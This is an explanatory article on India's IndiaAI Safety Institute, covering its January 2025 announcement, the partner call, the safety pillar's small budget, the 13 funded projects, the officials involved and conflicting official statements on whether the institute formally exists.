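# India's IndiaAI Safety Institute: founding and leadership

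## What the founding documents say

The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025 to carry out and coordinate research on AI safety in India. The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and the government planned it as a central hub that would work largely through universities, companies and other partners. Official statements since then conflict on whether the institute formally exists, so the exact wording of the first announcement is especially important.

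### AI safety institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a body, usually state-backed, that studies and tests AI systems for risk and advises government. The first ones grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time. Until then, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, companies had only briefed officials about the risks of such models; at Bletchley the participating companies committed to independent testing. Britain launched an institute to build the government's own ability to test, and by June 2024 the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union had followed.

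National AI safety institutes took different forms. The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards. Singapore gave the title to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University. The EU's AI Office had legal powers under the AI Act, whereas the British institute had no regulatory powers. Much of the Indian discussion in 2024 was about which kind of institute to set up.

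On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in an international network. The signatories of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) were the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany, Italy and the EU. India attended the summit but did not sign. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration the year before, and at Seoul it joined a broader ministerial statement endorsing the idea of such institutes, but the network is based on the Statement of Intent.

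India does not appear to have joined since. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, Kenya had joined, Germany and Italy were no longer on the list, and India was absent. The members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026, as they prepared to meet at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from AISI, the British institute that coordinates the network in 2026, listed ten members. India, which hosted the summit, was not among them. The same ten appear in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which followed a later meeting in Seoul. The membership lists do not show whether India ever asked to join. Some people in India wanted it to. Participants in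 a discussion summarised in Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* called membership essential and warned that the country would lose a say in international standards if it delayed.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for the Indian government's AI policy. On 7 March 2024 the Union Cabinet approved the ministry's IndiaAI Mission, with an outlay of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly 104 billion rupees). IndiaAI, a division of MeitY's Digital India Corporation, carries out the Mission.

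The Mission has seven parts, which the government calls pillars. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer to parliament, goes through them in turn:

- computing capacity, with a target of at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models
- skills, through fellowships and data laboratories in smaller cities
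- finance for startups
- an innovation centre to develop Indian multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text
- a platform for public-sector datasets
- the development of applications
- Safe and Trusted AI, which pays for tools, self-assessment checklists and guidelines

The institute was to be part of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. In December 2024, the pillar already had eight research projects, but the institute did not yet exist.

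### The debate before the announcement

In their essay for Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that an institute would give the Mission's safety work expertise and institutional backing and keep India in the international conversation. They also expected companies to like the idea, since a national capacity for testing might prevent heavier regulation. They ended by calling on the government to bring the interested parties together.

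Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, described two camps in India's debate over an AI safety institute. One wanted an institute on India's own terms that would act as a bridge between richer and poorer countries and provide testing skills the government lacked. The other, which included both company representatives and policymakers, feared another regulatory bureaucracy in a field already crowded with ministries, and suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri, then Carnegie India's director, based this account on his own conversations, so it reflects only the views of the people he met. He proposed dropping the foreign models altogether. The body, which need not be called an institute, could grow in a leading technology university or an incubation hub, offer laboratories and cheap computing to people working on agriculture,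 water or health, and leave regulation to the ministries.

Abhishek Singh, who headed the IndiaAI Mission, chaired MeitY's consultation on 7 October 2024. The ministry had sent questions in advance to Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, and to industry associations, several Indian Institutes of Technology, consultancies and civil society groups. *BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute* (Sanzgiri, 2024) lists most of these recipients. The questions appear in the Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024). The ministry asked what the institute's core objectives should be, what structure would suit them, how it could develop Indian safety tools for Indian conditions, and who its partners should be. It also asked how the institute should win support at home and what part it should play in setting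 global standards.

In its answers, the foundation, a New Delhi charity that works on digital access for poor communities, called for much more than an advisory body. It proposed that civil society groups hold at least 20 per cent of the seats, alongside ministries such as labour and health. It also wanted every new AI product to have a safety committee, with one outside member, and to be deployed only if that committee cleared it.

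Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* described the proposed institute as a body that would help set standards and guidelines without acting as a regulator. It was relaying a Hindustan Times report that relied on six unnamed people. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, also drawing on press reports, added that the institute would develop toolkits for Indian companies to evaluate their systems.

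Two weeks after the meeting, *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) proposed a design close to what the minister later announced. Sahiba was writing from The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank that had taken part in the consultation. She recommended a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central body sets the agenda and coordinates the work while partner organisations do much of it. She wanted the institute to advise as well as test and set standards, to concentrate on how hospitals, banks and logistics firms use AI, and to look for harms particular to India's languages and cultures. She also asked for good funding and first-rate researchers. She already expected the institute to come under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, so some of the resemblance may reflect what officials were telling people that autumn.

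### The parliamentary answer of December 2024

Until then, the claim that the institute would not regulate had reached the public mainly through anonymous sources. Derek O'Brien, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, sought an official answer. In a four-part question, he asked whether the government envisaged the institute as an adviser and not a regulator, and whether it had finalised a procedure for selecting the institute's members. In each case, he asked for details if so and reasons if not.

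Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, replied to all four parts together on 20 December 2024. Most of the reply covers India's place in a Stanford University ranking of countries in AI, its share of projects on the software platform GitHub, and progress under each of the seven pillars. The institute comes up only at the end, where Prasada reported that the government had consulted industry, academia, civil society and international bodies about the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model", with the aim of making it "a key pillar in advancing AI governance".

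That answers none of the four parts of the question. A key pillar of governance could be either an adviser or a regulator. Prasada did not say how members would be selected, or even that the procedure was still under discussion. He also did not report any decision to create the institute, which was announced six weeks later.

### The announcement of 30 January 2025

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and IT, announced the institute to the press in New Delhi. Three official texts record the announcement: a press release, the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025); a longer version that the government's Press Information Bureau put out the same day, the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025); and an article from the following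 day, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). All three contain the same four sentences about the institute, almost word for word, and almost nothing else about it.

The institute's stated purpose is "to address AI risks & Safety Challenges", and it will work with academia, startups, industry and government departments towards safety, security and trust in AI. These statements don't name particular risks or types of AI system. A tweet from the ministry that day was slightly more specific. It described the institute as enabling researchers and developers to produce tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety, which suggests that its main job is to help others do the work. The list of partners doesn't mention civil society groups, which had been at the consultation, although the phrase "all relevant stakeholders" leaves room for them.

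The third sentence commits the institute to "indigenous research and development", based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. This reflects the consultation question about Indian tools for Indian conditions. Sahiba had argued for this approach in October on the grounds that the implications of AI differ between cultures and that an Indian body would be well placed to find the harms that arise in India. The concern at Bletchley, by contrast, was the most powerful models, whatever country they served. The third sentence commits the institute to doing research, but not to examining any particular company's product.

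According to the fourth sentence, the IndiaAI Mission will incubate the institute. An incubator normally supports a new organisation until it can operate independently, so the word suggests that the institute may later become separate, but the ministry gave no date or form for that. The question has some practical importance because the Mission has a four-year sunset clause, which runs out in March 2028 if counted from the Cabinet's approval.

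The institute will follow a hub and spoke model, with research institutions and private partners "joining the hub and taking up projects" under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The ministry did not explain who would run the hub or how it would choose partners. The eight projects listed in the releases were the ones Prasada had already reported to parliament in December, so the institute was joining work that was already being funded.

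Safety was a small part of the day's announcements. The longer release has a headline about an Indian AI model, and it mentions the institute and the government's "techno-legal approach" to AI only after several paragraphs on computing. Vaishnaw announced that ten companies had qualified to supply about 18,700 GPUs, against a target of 10,000, and that a subsidy of up to 40 per cent would bring the price below ₹100 an hour. He invited proposals to build Indian foundation models, the large general models on which developers base more specific products, and offered grants, computing credits and equity investment. He also named 18 applications that would receive funding, chosen from more than 900. They were in agriculture, learning disabilities, and climate change and disaster management.

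### What is missing

The table lists the details someone would look for to establish what the government created that day, along with the closest match for each in the three texts.

| Particular | Nearest thing in the texts |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | A place under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. No statute, government order or registration for the institute itself. |
| Budget | ₹10,372 crore for the whole Mission. No sum for the institute, or for its pillar. |
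| Staff | Partners who will take up projects. No posts and no numbers. |
| Head | The names of ministers and officials at the event, none of them as head of the institute. |
| Start date | "Will be set up". No date. |
| Power to test models | Research and development, and a call for projects on stress-testing tools. No right of access to anyone's model. |
| Power to compel disclosure | Cooperation with industry. No duty on companies to hand over anything. |

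The ministry's release gives no budget for the institute, though its annexes are detailed enough to list the price of renting a single AMD MI300X chip, ₹210.28 an hour.

The lack of a testing role is more striking, because two obvious jobs for a testing body came up at the same event and the ministry gave the institute no part in either. Vaishnaw told reporters that DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose code is openly available, could run on Indian servers after security checks. Applicants for foundation-model funding would also have to comply with data protection and IT law and have strategies for reducing bias.

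A press release is good evidence that a minister made an announcement on a certain day and of the words the ministry chose for it, but much weaker evidence of what existed at the time. The Press Information Bureau's release is inconsistent about the computing facility, which "now houses" 18,693 GPUs in one passage, while in others about 10,000 are available and the rest will arrive soon. The quantities it gives for three groups of chips add up to 21,576. The Indian AI model is six months away near the top of the release and eight to ten months away further down. The drafting is too loose to infer much from whether an official wrote "establishing", "creation" or "setting up".

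The three texts repeat one paragraph, so they are not independent sources. They show that the government announced an institute on 30 January 2025 and promised to set it up. Formally creating an institute would normally produce other documents, such as an order, a budget line, a registration or a letter of appointment. None of these appears in a press release, but ministries rarely put them there, so their absence does not prove that none existed. Twenty months later, on 1 October 2026, Hindustan Times could still publish an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

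## The partner call and the funded projects

On 9 May 2025, IndiaAI published a call for expressions of interest, the Indian government's usual way of inviting organisations to apply for a role or a grant. The call gave the first details of what the hub would ask of its partners. According to the call, the institute "has been established". Later official statements contradict this, but the call is still the main public account of how the hub and spoke model should work.

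### The mandate

IndiaAI gave the institute four jobs:

- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines, protocols and best practices for governing AI in India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems", which the call does not define

The January announcement had included only the first job and had not mentioned benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different AI models.

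IndiaAI also made the institute responsible for ensuring that AI in India is safe and for protecting citizens "from any harm from the use of AI". But neither the call nor the January announcement gives the institute any powers over companies.

### From application to assigned work

Public universities, research institutes, private colleges with AI programmes, government agencies, startups, companies and trusts could all apply. This opened the call to many of the civil society groups missing from the January list of partners. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants for charities, Indian citizens or people of Indian origin also had to hold at least 51 per cent of the applicant's shares, and the applicant could not be a subsidiary of a foreign corporation. The Indian subsidiaries of Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM therefore could not become partners, although the ministry had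 sent those companies its consultation questions in October 2024. Any work with them on testing would need a separate arrangement.

Each organisation could submit one proposal of up to 20 pages, alone or with others, explaining where it could help. fundsforNGOs lists seven areas: safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, capacity building, product development, testing and evaluation, and AI metrology (the science of measuring how AI systems behave).

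A selected partner would then create an institute cell, a unit within its own organisation that carries out the work the institute assigns. Kumar reports in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, an article for a startup news site, that an expert with more than ten years' experience in AI must lead the cell. The cell also needs at least three technical staff, one of whom must work at MeitY in New Delhi. The New Delhi posting could matter a good deal, because the call does not mention any staff for the hub itself. With twenty partners, for example, the ministry would have had twenty of their employees working there, enough for a small coordinating office.

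According to fundsforNGOs, the institute would divide the work among the cells based on each partner's expertise, the areas the partner had offered to cover, its detailed proposal for each area, the people in its cell, and the institute's own work plan. The call page does not include that work plan. IndiaAI also describes each partner's scope of work as "dynamic", so a partner would commit staff without knowing exactly what they would be doing a year later. The government benefits because it can use existing laboratories and doesn't have to recruit a large staff of its own.

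Kumar reports that partners must also cover at least half of a project's cost from their own resources, that they cannot spend IndiaAI's money on hardware, and that limits apply to overheads and travel. The call page leaves the financial terms to a separate guidelines document, so the 50 per cent figure comes from Kumar alone. Universities also needed a working laboratory, with servers and project staff, before they applied. An Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), one of the country's leading public engineering universities, could probably meet these requirements more easily than a small charity or a new startup.

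IndiaAI moved the call's deadline from 9 June 2025 to 9 July without giving a reason on the call page. It does not appear to have published a list of selected partners since then, so outsiders cannot tell whether any cell exists. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*, a progress report from mid-2025, describes the call as an invitation "to set up" the institute.

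### The pillar's budget

The cost-sharing rule is easier to understand alongside the Mission's budget. On 20 December 2024, the day Prasada answered O'Brien's question about the institute, he also answered another Rajya Sabha member's question about the budget. That answer, MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), divides the outlay as follows. The percentages are calculated from its figures.

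| Component | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | |

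The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets about 0.2% of the Mission's budget. The Mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency, and the next smallest pillar, the datasets platform, gets almost ten times as much. Safety receives about ₹4 crore a year over the five-year period stated in the answer, which is a year longer than the period in the Mission's sunset clause.

Safety research costs far less than buying time on thousands of GPUs, so a small share of the budget doesn't by itself prove neglect. The absolute sum is still tight. A separate project call, IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, caps grants at ₹1 crore for one year. The pillar's entire budget would cover about 20 grants of that size. If the 13 projects funded so far cost ₹1 crore each, about ₹7 crore would remain for everything else, including the institute. The government's project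 lists don't give the actual grant amounts.

The ministry drew up this budget before it announced the institute and may have added money since. The only later figure, also ₹20.46 crore, is in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. But the committee was quoting the ministry's evidence and had begun its hearings in January 2025, so the figure may have been old by the time the report came out.

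Spending across the Mission has also been slower than planned. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian policy research centre Takshashila Institution, puts actual spending in the 2024–25 financial year at ₹19.24 crore, less than the safety pillar's five-year allocation. The government cut its 2025–26 estimate from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Together, the three years come to less than a fifth of the approved outlay. These totals don't show how much reached the safety pillar.

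### Two calls and 13 projects

The pillar has funded research through two calls for projects, both separate from the call for partners. The first produced eight projects. NDTV reported in October 2024 that the ministry had received more than 2,000 proposals, so it accepted about 1 in 250. MeitY's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024) includes the eight in the list that the ministry gave parliament on 11 December.

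IndiaAI opened the second call on 10 December 2024 and closed it on 9 February 2025. Press Information Bureau's *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies* (2024) lists its five themes: watermarking and labelling of AI-generated content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing, and deepfake detection. The government named five winners from more than 400 proposals on 7 October 2025, in Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

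The table groups all 13 projects by purpose and lists the lead institution first. The descriptions of the first eight come from an annex to MeitY's January 2025 press release. NIT stands for National Institute of Technology, and TEC for the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body. IIIT refers to a group of institutes of information technology.

| Purpose | Project | Institutions | Call |
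|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Synthetic data and training methods that reduce bias | IIT Roorkee | First |
| Bias | Reducing bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis | NIT Raipur | First |
| Bias | Gender bias in agricultural language models | Digital Futures Lab, with Karya | Second |
| Privacy and unlearning | Making generative models forget selected material | IIT Jodhpur | First |
| Privacy and unlearning | Privacy-preserving training that withstands attacks | IIT Delhi, with IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | First |
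| Privacy and unlearning | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security in crowds | DIAT Pune, with Mindgraph Technology | First |
| Deepfake detection | Saakshya, a framework for detection and governance | IIT Jodhpur, with IIT Madras | Second |
| Deepfake detection | AI Vishleshak, for fake audio and video and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, with Himachal Pradesh's Directorate of Forensic Services | Second |
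| Deepfake detection | Real-time detection of fake voices | IIT Kharagpur | Second |
| Auditing and testing | Certification of AI systems for fairness | IIIT Delhi, with TEC | First |
| Auditing and testing | ParakhAI, a toolkit for involving citizens in audits of algorithms | Civic Data Labs | First |
| Auditing and testing | Track-LLM, a governance testing framework for language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, with TEC | First |
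| Auditing and testing | Anvil, for penetration testing of generative AI | Globals ITES, with IIIT Dharwad | Second |

Some of these projects are quite close to what a safety institute might do. IIIT Delhi's certification process involves assessing the risk of bias in a system, working out suitable metrics, and then testing the system against them. Anvil applies penetration testing to language models, with testers trying to break into a system before an attacker does. IIT Jodhpur's unlearning project aims to remove chosen material from a trained model with as little damage as possible to its general performance.

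Other projects are safety research only in a broad sense. The DIAT Pune project would analyse human activity in crowded places for security purposes, and its safety component is that the results should be interpretable and protect privacy. None of the 13 titles mentions frontier models, the main concern at Bletchley, although Track-LLM and Anvil could help test them. No project on the list obviously matches the partner call's fourth job, preparing for next-generation systems.

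The second group of projects also differs from what IndiaAI had advertised. Three of the five are on deepfakes, and none is listed under the advertised themes of watermarking, ethical frameworks or risk assessment. The winners' list has two headings that were not among the published themes, bias mitigation and penetration testing. The committee may have fitted good proposals under new headings or found the proposals on the other themes too weak. The government did not explain the change.

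The ministry chose the first eight projects before it announced the institute. It chose the other five afterwards, but from a call already open when Vaishnaw made the announcement. The October 2025 release credits IndiaAI and a "multi-stakeholder committee" with the work and does not mention the institute, a hub or any cells, even though the deadline for partners had passed three months earlier. The projects are therefore good evidence of what the Safe and Trusted AI pillar has funded, but not of a working hub assigning research to its partners.

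### Saakshya

IIT Jodhpur leads the Saakshya project (Hindi for "evidence"), with IIT Madras as its partner. The government selected it under the second call, which invited tools that could identify deepfakes in real time. Applications were due by 9 February 2025, and the government announced the selection almost eight months later.

The project's full title describes a "Multi-Agent, RAG-Enhanced Framework". A multi-agent system divides a task among several AI programs. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. Perhaps some agents would examine a suspicious video while others looked up similar cases or the rules that apply, but the October release doesn't describe the method. It also doesn't give the size of the grant, the completion date or the researchers' names.

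No paper, dataset or software under the name Saakshya appears to have come out since, though the team may have published work under another title and the project may still be progressing. IndiaAI's rules for the stress-testing call require grant holders to send it progress reports at least every six months and to secure any legal protection their results need before publishing them. If Saakshya has similar terms, IndiaAI should already have a progress report on it, though the report may never be made public.

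### The missing benchmarks

Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) quoted Mayank Vatsa, a senior professor at IIT Jodhpur who works on AI, as saying that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". The article appeared on 7 October 2026, exactly a year after the government named the second group of projects.

Benchmarks were part of the first job IndiaAI had given the institute 17 months earlier. If Vatsa's sweeping claim is right, neither the institute nor anyone else in India had produced one.

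The funded project closest to a benchmark is the one on gender bias in agricultural language models, led by Digital Futures Lab. Its title includes "Digital Public Goods (DPG) for Benchmarking", meaning openly available materials that others could use to test their own models. Such a benchmark might check whether a model gives a woman different farming advice from a man who asks the same question. IndiaAI has therefore funded work towards a benchmark, but this doesn't contradict Vatsa, who was talking about what India had finished. The project was at most about a year into its funding.

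Even a finished benchmark might not settle the argument, because IndiaAI treats bias as a safety problem, while some researchers use "AI safety" more narrowly, for dangers such as misuse of highly capable models or loss of control over them. Business Standard's report does not include Vatsa's definition of the term.

IndiaAI's funding rules may also favour work other than benchmarks. In its stress-testing call, IndiaAI ruled out "one-off benchmarks lacking reusability" and asked for tools that organisations could deploy. A reusable benchmark would still qualify, and one that tested models on mixed Indian languages would fit the call well.

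Vatsa has a link to this programme through IIT Jodhpur, which leads two of the 13 projects. The official lists name only institutions, so they don't show whether he works on either. The same article reports that Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, put the number of projects under the pillar at 13. That total had not changed in a year, but he said the Mission intended to add more after the institute was formally constituted.

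## Who is responsible, and whether the institute has been formally set up

When Shrivastava spoke about the institute's formal establishment in October 2026, he had been the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer for four months. The Mission's chief executive was equally new. The minister who had announced the institute was still in office. The government has announced who holds each of these posts, but it does not appear to have named a head of the institute.

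### Ministers and officials

Ashwini Vaishnaw, who is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, has been politically responsible for the institute from the start. Jitin Prasada, his junior minister, answers questions about the institute in parliament.

At the time of the announcement, the Mission was run by Abhishek Singh, its chief executive, and Kavita Bhatia, its chief operating officer, according to IndiaAI's article on the event. Singh was also an additional secretary at MeitY, and by November 2025 he headed the National Informatics Centre as well, which runs much of the government's computing, according to Digital India, the government's digital programme. Bhatia was also a senior scientist at the ministry.

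S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, is the ministry's most senior civil servant, ranking below the ministers and above the people running the Mission. He has no title at the institute, but he chairs the expert committee that advises the government on AI policy. He was still secretary on 31 October 2026, when he launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026).

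The Mission replaced both of its top officials on 5 June 2026. Saurabh Vijay became chief executive and Sudeep Shrivastava chief operating officer, according to a news agency report carried by NewKerala, *Saurabh Vijay Takes Charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission, Driving AI Ecosystem* (2026). Vijay heads the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which issues the country's Aadhaar identity numbers. The Mission still used his UIDAI title when it welcomed him, so he seems to hold both jobs. He is a career administrator with an engineering degree from IIT Delhi, and previously managed spending in Maharashtra's finance department. Shrivastava is a joint secretary at MeitY and still held both posts in October. The Mission does not appear to have announced further changes by early December.

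The agency's report on the appointments also covered the Mission's progress on GPUs, Indian language models, applications, student support and data laboratories, but it did not mention the safety pillar or the institute. That is roughly what one would expect, given that safety has 0.2% of the budget. With so small a share, the institute can't count on much attention from a chief executive who also has to run the rest of the Mission and the identity authority, so it would benefit from having its own director.

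### The missing director

There is no known public announcement of a director. The post may still be filled, since the ministry could have appointed someone without publicising it or asked an existing official to act as head, but it would be odd to keep such an appointment quiet. The US Department of Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director of the American institute in February 2024, about three months after announcing the institute. By the end of November 2026, 22 months had passed since India announced its own.

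IndiaAI appoints directors for parts of the Mission. It named one for its datasets platform in March 2025, two months after Vaishnaw announced the institute. So a general habit of running everything from the chief executive's office can't explain why the institute has no named director.

Somebody has to divide the work among the institute's partners, but the May 2025 call for partners does not name that person or describe the post. Applicants with questions were to write to a ministry mailbox labelled for a fellow on India's team for the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. That suggests the institute had no office of its own to handle enquiries that spring, although ministries often use whatever mailbox is convenient.

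Derek O'Brien asked in December 2024 how the government would select the institute's members. Almost two years later, the ministry does not appear to have published a procedure.

### Balaraman Ravindran and IIT Madras

Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, is the academic with the clearest documented role in India's AI governance. He chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025, and he attended the launch with Krishnan, Singh and Bhatia. In April 2026 the ministry made him a member of its Technology and Policy Expert Committee.

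Both roles are advisory and neither gives him a position in the institute, so they are not grounds for calling him its head or chief scientist. He may well have influenced its design, since the guidelines recommend creating the institute.

IIT Madras is also the junior partner in the Saakshya deepfake project, and it has a government-funded centre of excellence in AI. New India Samachar (2026), an official government magazine, puts the centre's cost at ₹500 crore, about 24 times the five-year allocation for the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The centre is a separate scheme announced in the 2025–26 budget. IndiaAI has not announced that the university hosts an institute cell, though it would be an obvious candidate.

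### Who decides, who advises and who tests

The guidelines describe an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it, and an AI Safety Institute. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a background paper from 15 February, lists all three as new national institutions that the guidelines recommend establishing. A white paper from the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief scientist, had described the same three bodies in January.

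The government created the first two on 13 April 2026. By then the coordinating body had become the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). Vaishnaw chairs it and Prasada is vice-chair, according to World Trade Scanner's *AI Governance Body to Coordinate National Strategy* (2026). The wider name reflects the group's two origins. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, on a government information portal, traces the group to the guidelines and to the government's Economic Survey, which called for a body to match the spread of AI to labour-market conditions.

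The group is responsible for policy decisions. Under MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), it coordinates ministries and sectoral regulators, oversees cross-sector questions, and issues guidelines to hold firms accountable. Officials told Aryan (2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*) that they also expected the group to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI in India, and to concentrate funding on a few uses in health, agriculture and education, with measurable results in 12 to 18 months.

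The expert committee advises the governance group on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and India's diplomacy on AI. Its founding order, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), makes Krishnan chairman and appoints Ravindran, IIT Gandhinagar director Rajat Moona and representatives of three industry associations. *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, likewise describes the group as setting the direction and the committee as supplying expertise. The order doesn't mention the safety institute, and nobody sits on the committee as the institute's representative.

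On paper, the institute's job includes testing AI systems. The January 2025 announcement included research but no testing role. By the summer of 2026 the government had issued a fuller description, which Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* reproduces from a Press Information Bureau release. Under that description, the institute is to carry out safety research, develop standards, and "test AI systems and evaluate emerging risks". The government did not explain which systems the institute would test, or how it would get access to a model if the owner refused.

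The guidelines don't provide that access. Prasada told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that they introduce no new statutory mechanisms, such as independent audits or new oversight bodies, and rely on existing IT and data protection laws and the rules for each sector (Press Information Bureau, 2025). His statement comes closest to answering O'Brien's question, a year earlier, about whether the institute would be an adviser or a regulator. If the guidelines create no statutory oversight body and the institute is one of the bodies they recommend, then it is not a regulator under them, though Prasada did not say so himself.

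The arrangement also concentrates these roles in one ministry. MeitY's minister chairs the decision-making group, its secretary chairs the advisory committee, and its IndiaAI Mission is incubating the institute that would do the testing. The Mission is also paying 12 organisations to develop Indian models. If the institute tested those models, it would be checking products its own parent had funded, which is an argument for giving it some independence when the government formally sets it up.

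The legal position may change. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw said that India now needed a regulatory framework for AI and that he would ask his department for a consultation paper centred on safety, to be published within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments. The institute is the only one of the three bodies whose description includes testing AI systems, which would matter if the eventual rules require such testing.

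### The statements on formal status

Official sources described the institute as established in May 2025 and at work in March 2026, but a government release from the summer of 2026 described it as still being established. The statements from late July conflict most directly. Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary for people taking the civil service examination, reports from an official release of 27 July that the institute "has been set up". The release on Vikaspedia describes the institute as still "being established", and SuperKalam (2026), another examination site, dates what appears to be that release to 30 July, three days later.

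The non-governmental Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) described both the institute and the governance group as still being set up in February 2026.

| Date | Source | Status of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | IndiaAI, article | "will be set up" |
| 9 May 2025 | IndiaAI, partner call | "has been established" |
| 15 February 2026 | Press Information Bureau, background paper | Recommended by the guidelines |
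| 17 February 2026 | Takshashila Institution, report | "ongoing efforts in establishing" it |
| 16–31 March 2026 | New India Samachar, official magazine | "is working" |
| 27 July 2026 | Ease My Prep, summary of an official release | "has been set up" |
| About 30 July 2026 | Vikaspedia, copy of an official release | "is being established" |
| 1 October 2026 | Hindustan Times, headline of an opinion piece | India "must urgently get its own" |
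| 7 October 2026 | Business Standard, report of Shrivastava's remarks | More projects to follow its "formal constitution" |

The magazine's entry deserves less weight than the others. The same page describes eight projects as under way and others as still being evaluated, on themes such as watermarking and deepfake detection, but the government had named the five winners of that second round in October 2025. The magazine's editors were probably reusing text at least five months old, so "is working" is weak evidence of the situation in March 2026.

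The 27 July summary is a third party's paraphrase, and its writer could easily have changed "is being set up" to "has been set up" when condensing a long release into a few bullet points. The Vikaspedia page is better evidence of what the government was saying that week because it reproduces the official text at length.

Shrivastava's remark carries the most authority because he helps run the programme to which the institute belongs, but Business Standard paraphrased him. It wrote that the Mission intended to increase the number of projects "following the formal constitution" of the institute. This more naturally means that the formal constitution was still to come, which fits the opinion piece published six days earlier, though read strictly it could mean that it had already happened.

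### Can the statements be reconciled?

There may be two institutes. The guidelines recommended establishing an AI Safety Institute nine months after Vaishnaw had announced one, which is strange if they meant the same body. The July 2026 release also mentions an "AI Safety Institute (AISI)", begun as a result of the guidelines, and separately an "IndiaAI Safety Institute" that is being set up as a research hub. Perhaps the Mission's hub was a first step and the guidelines called for a larger national body.

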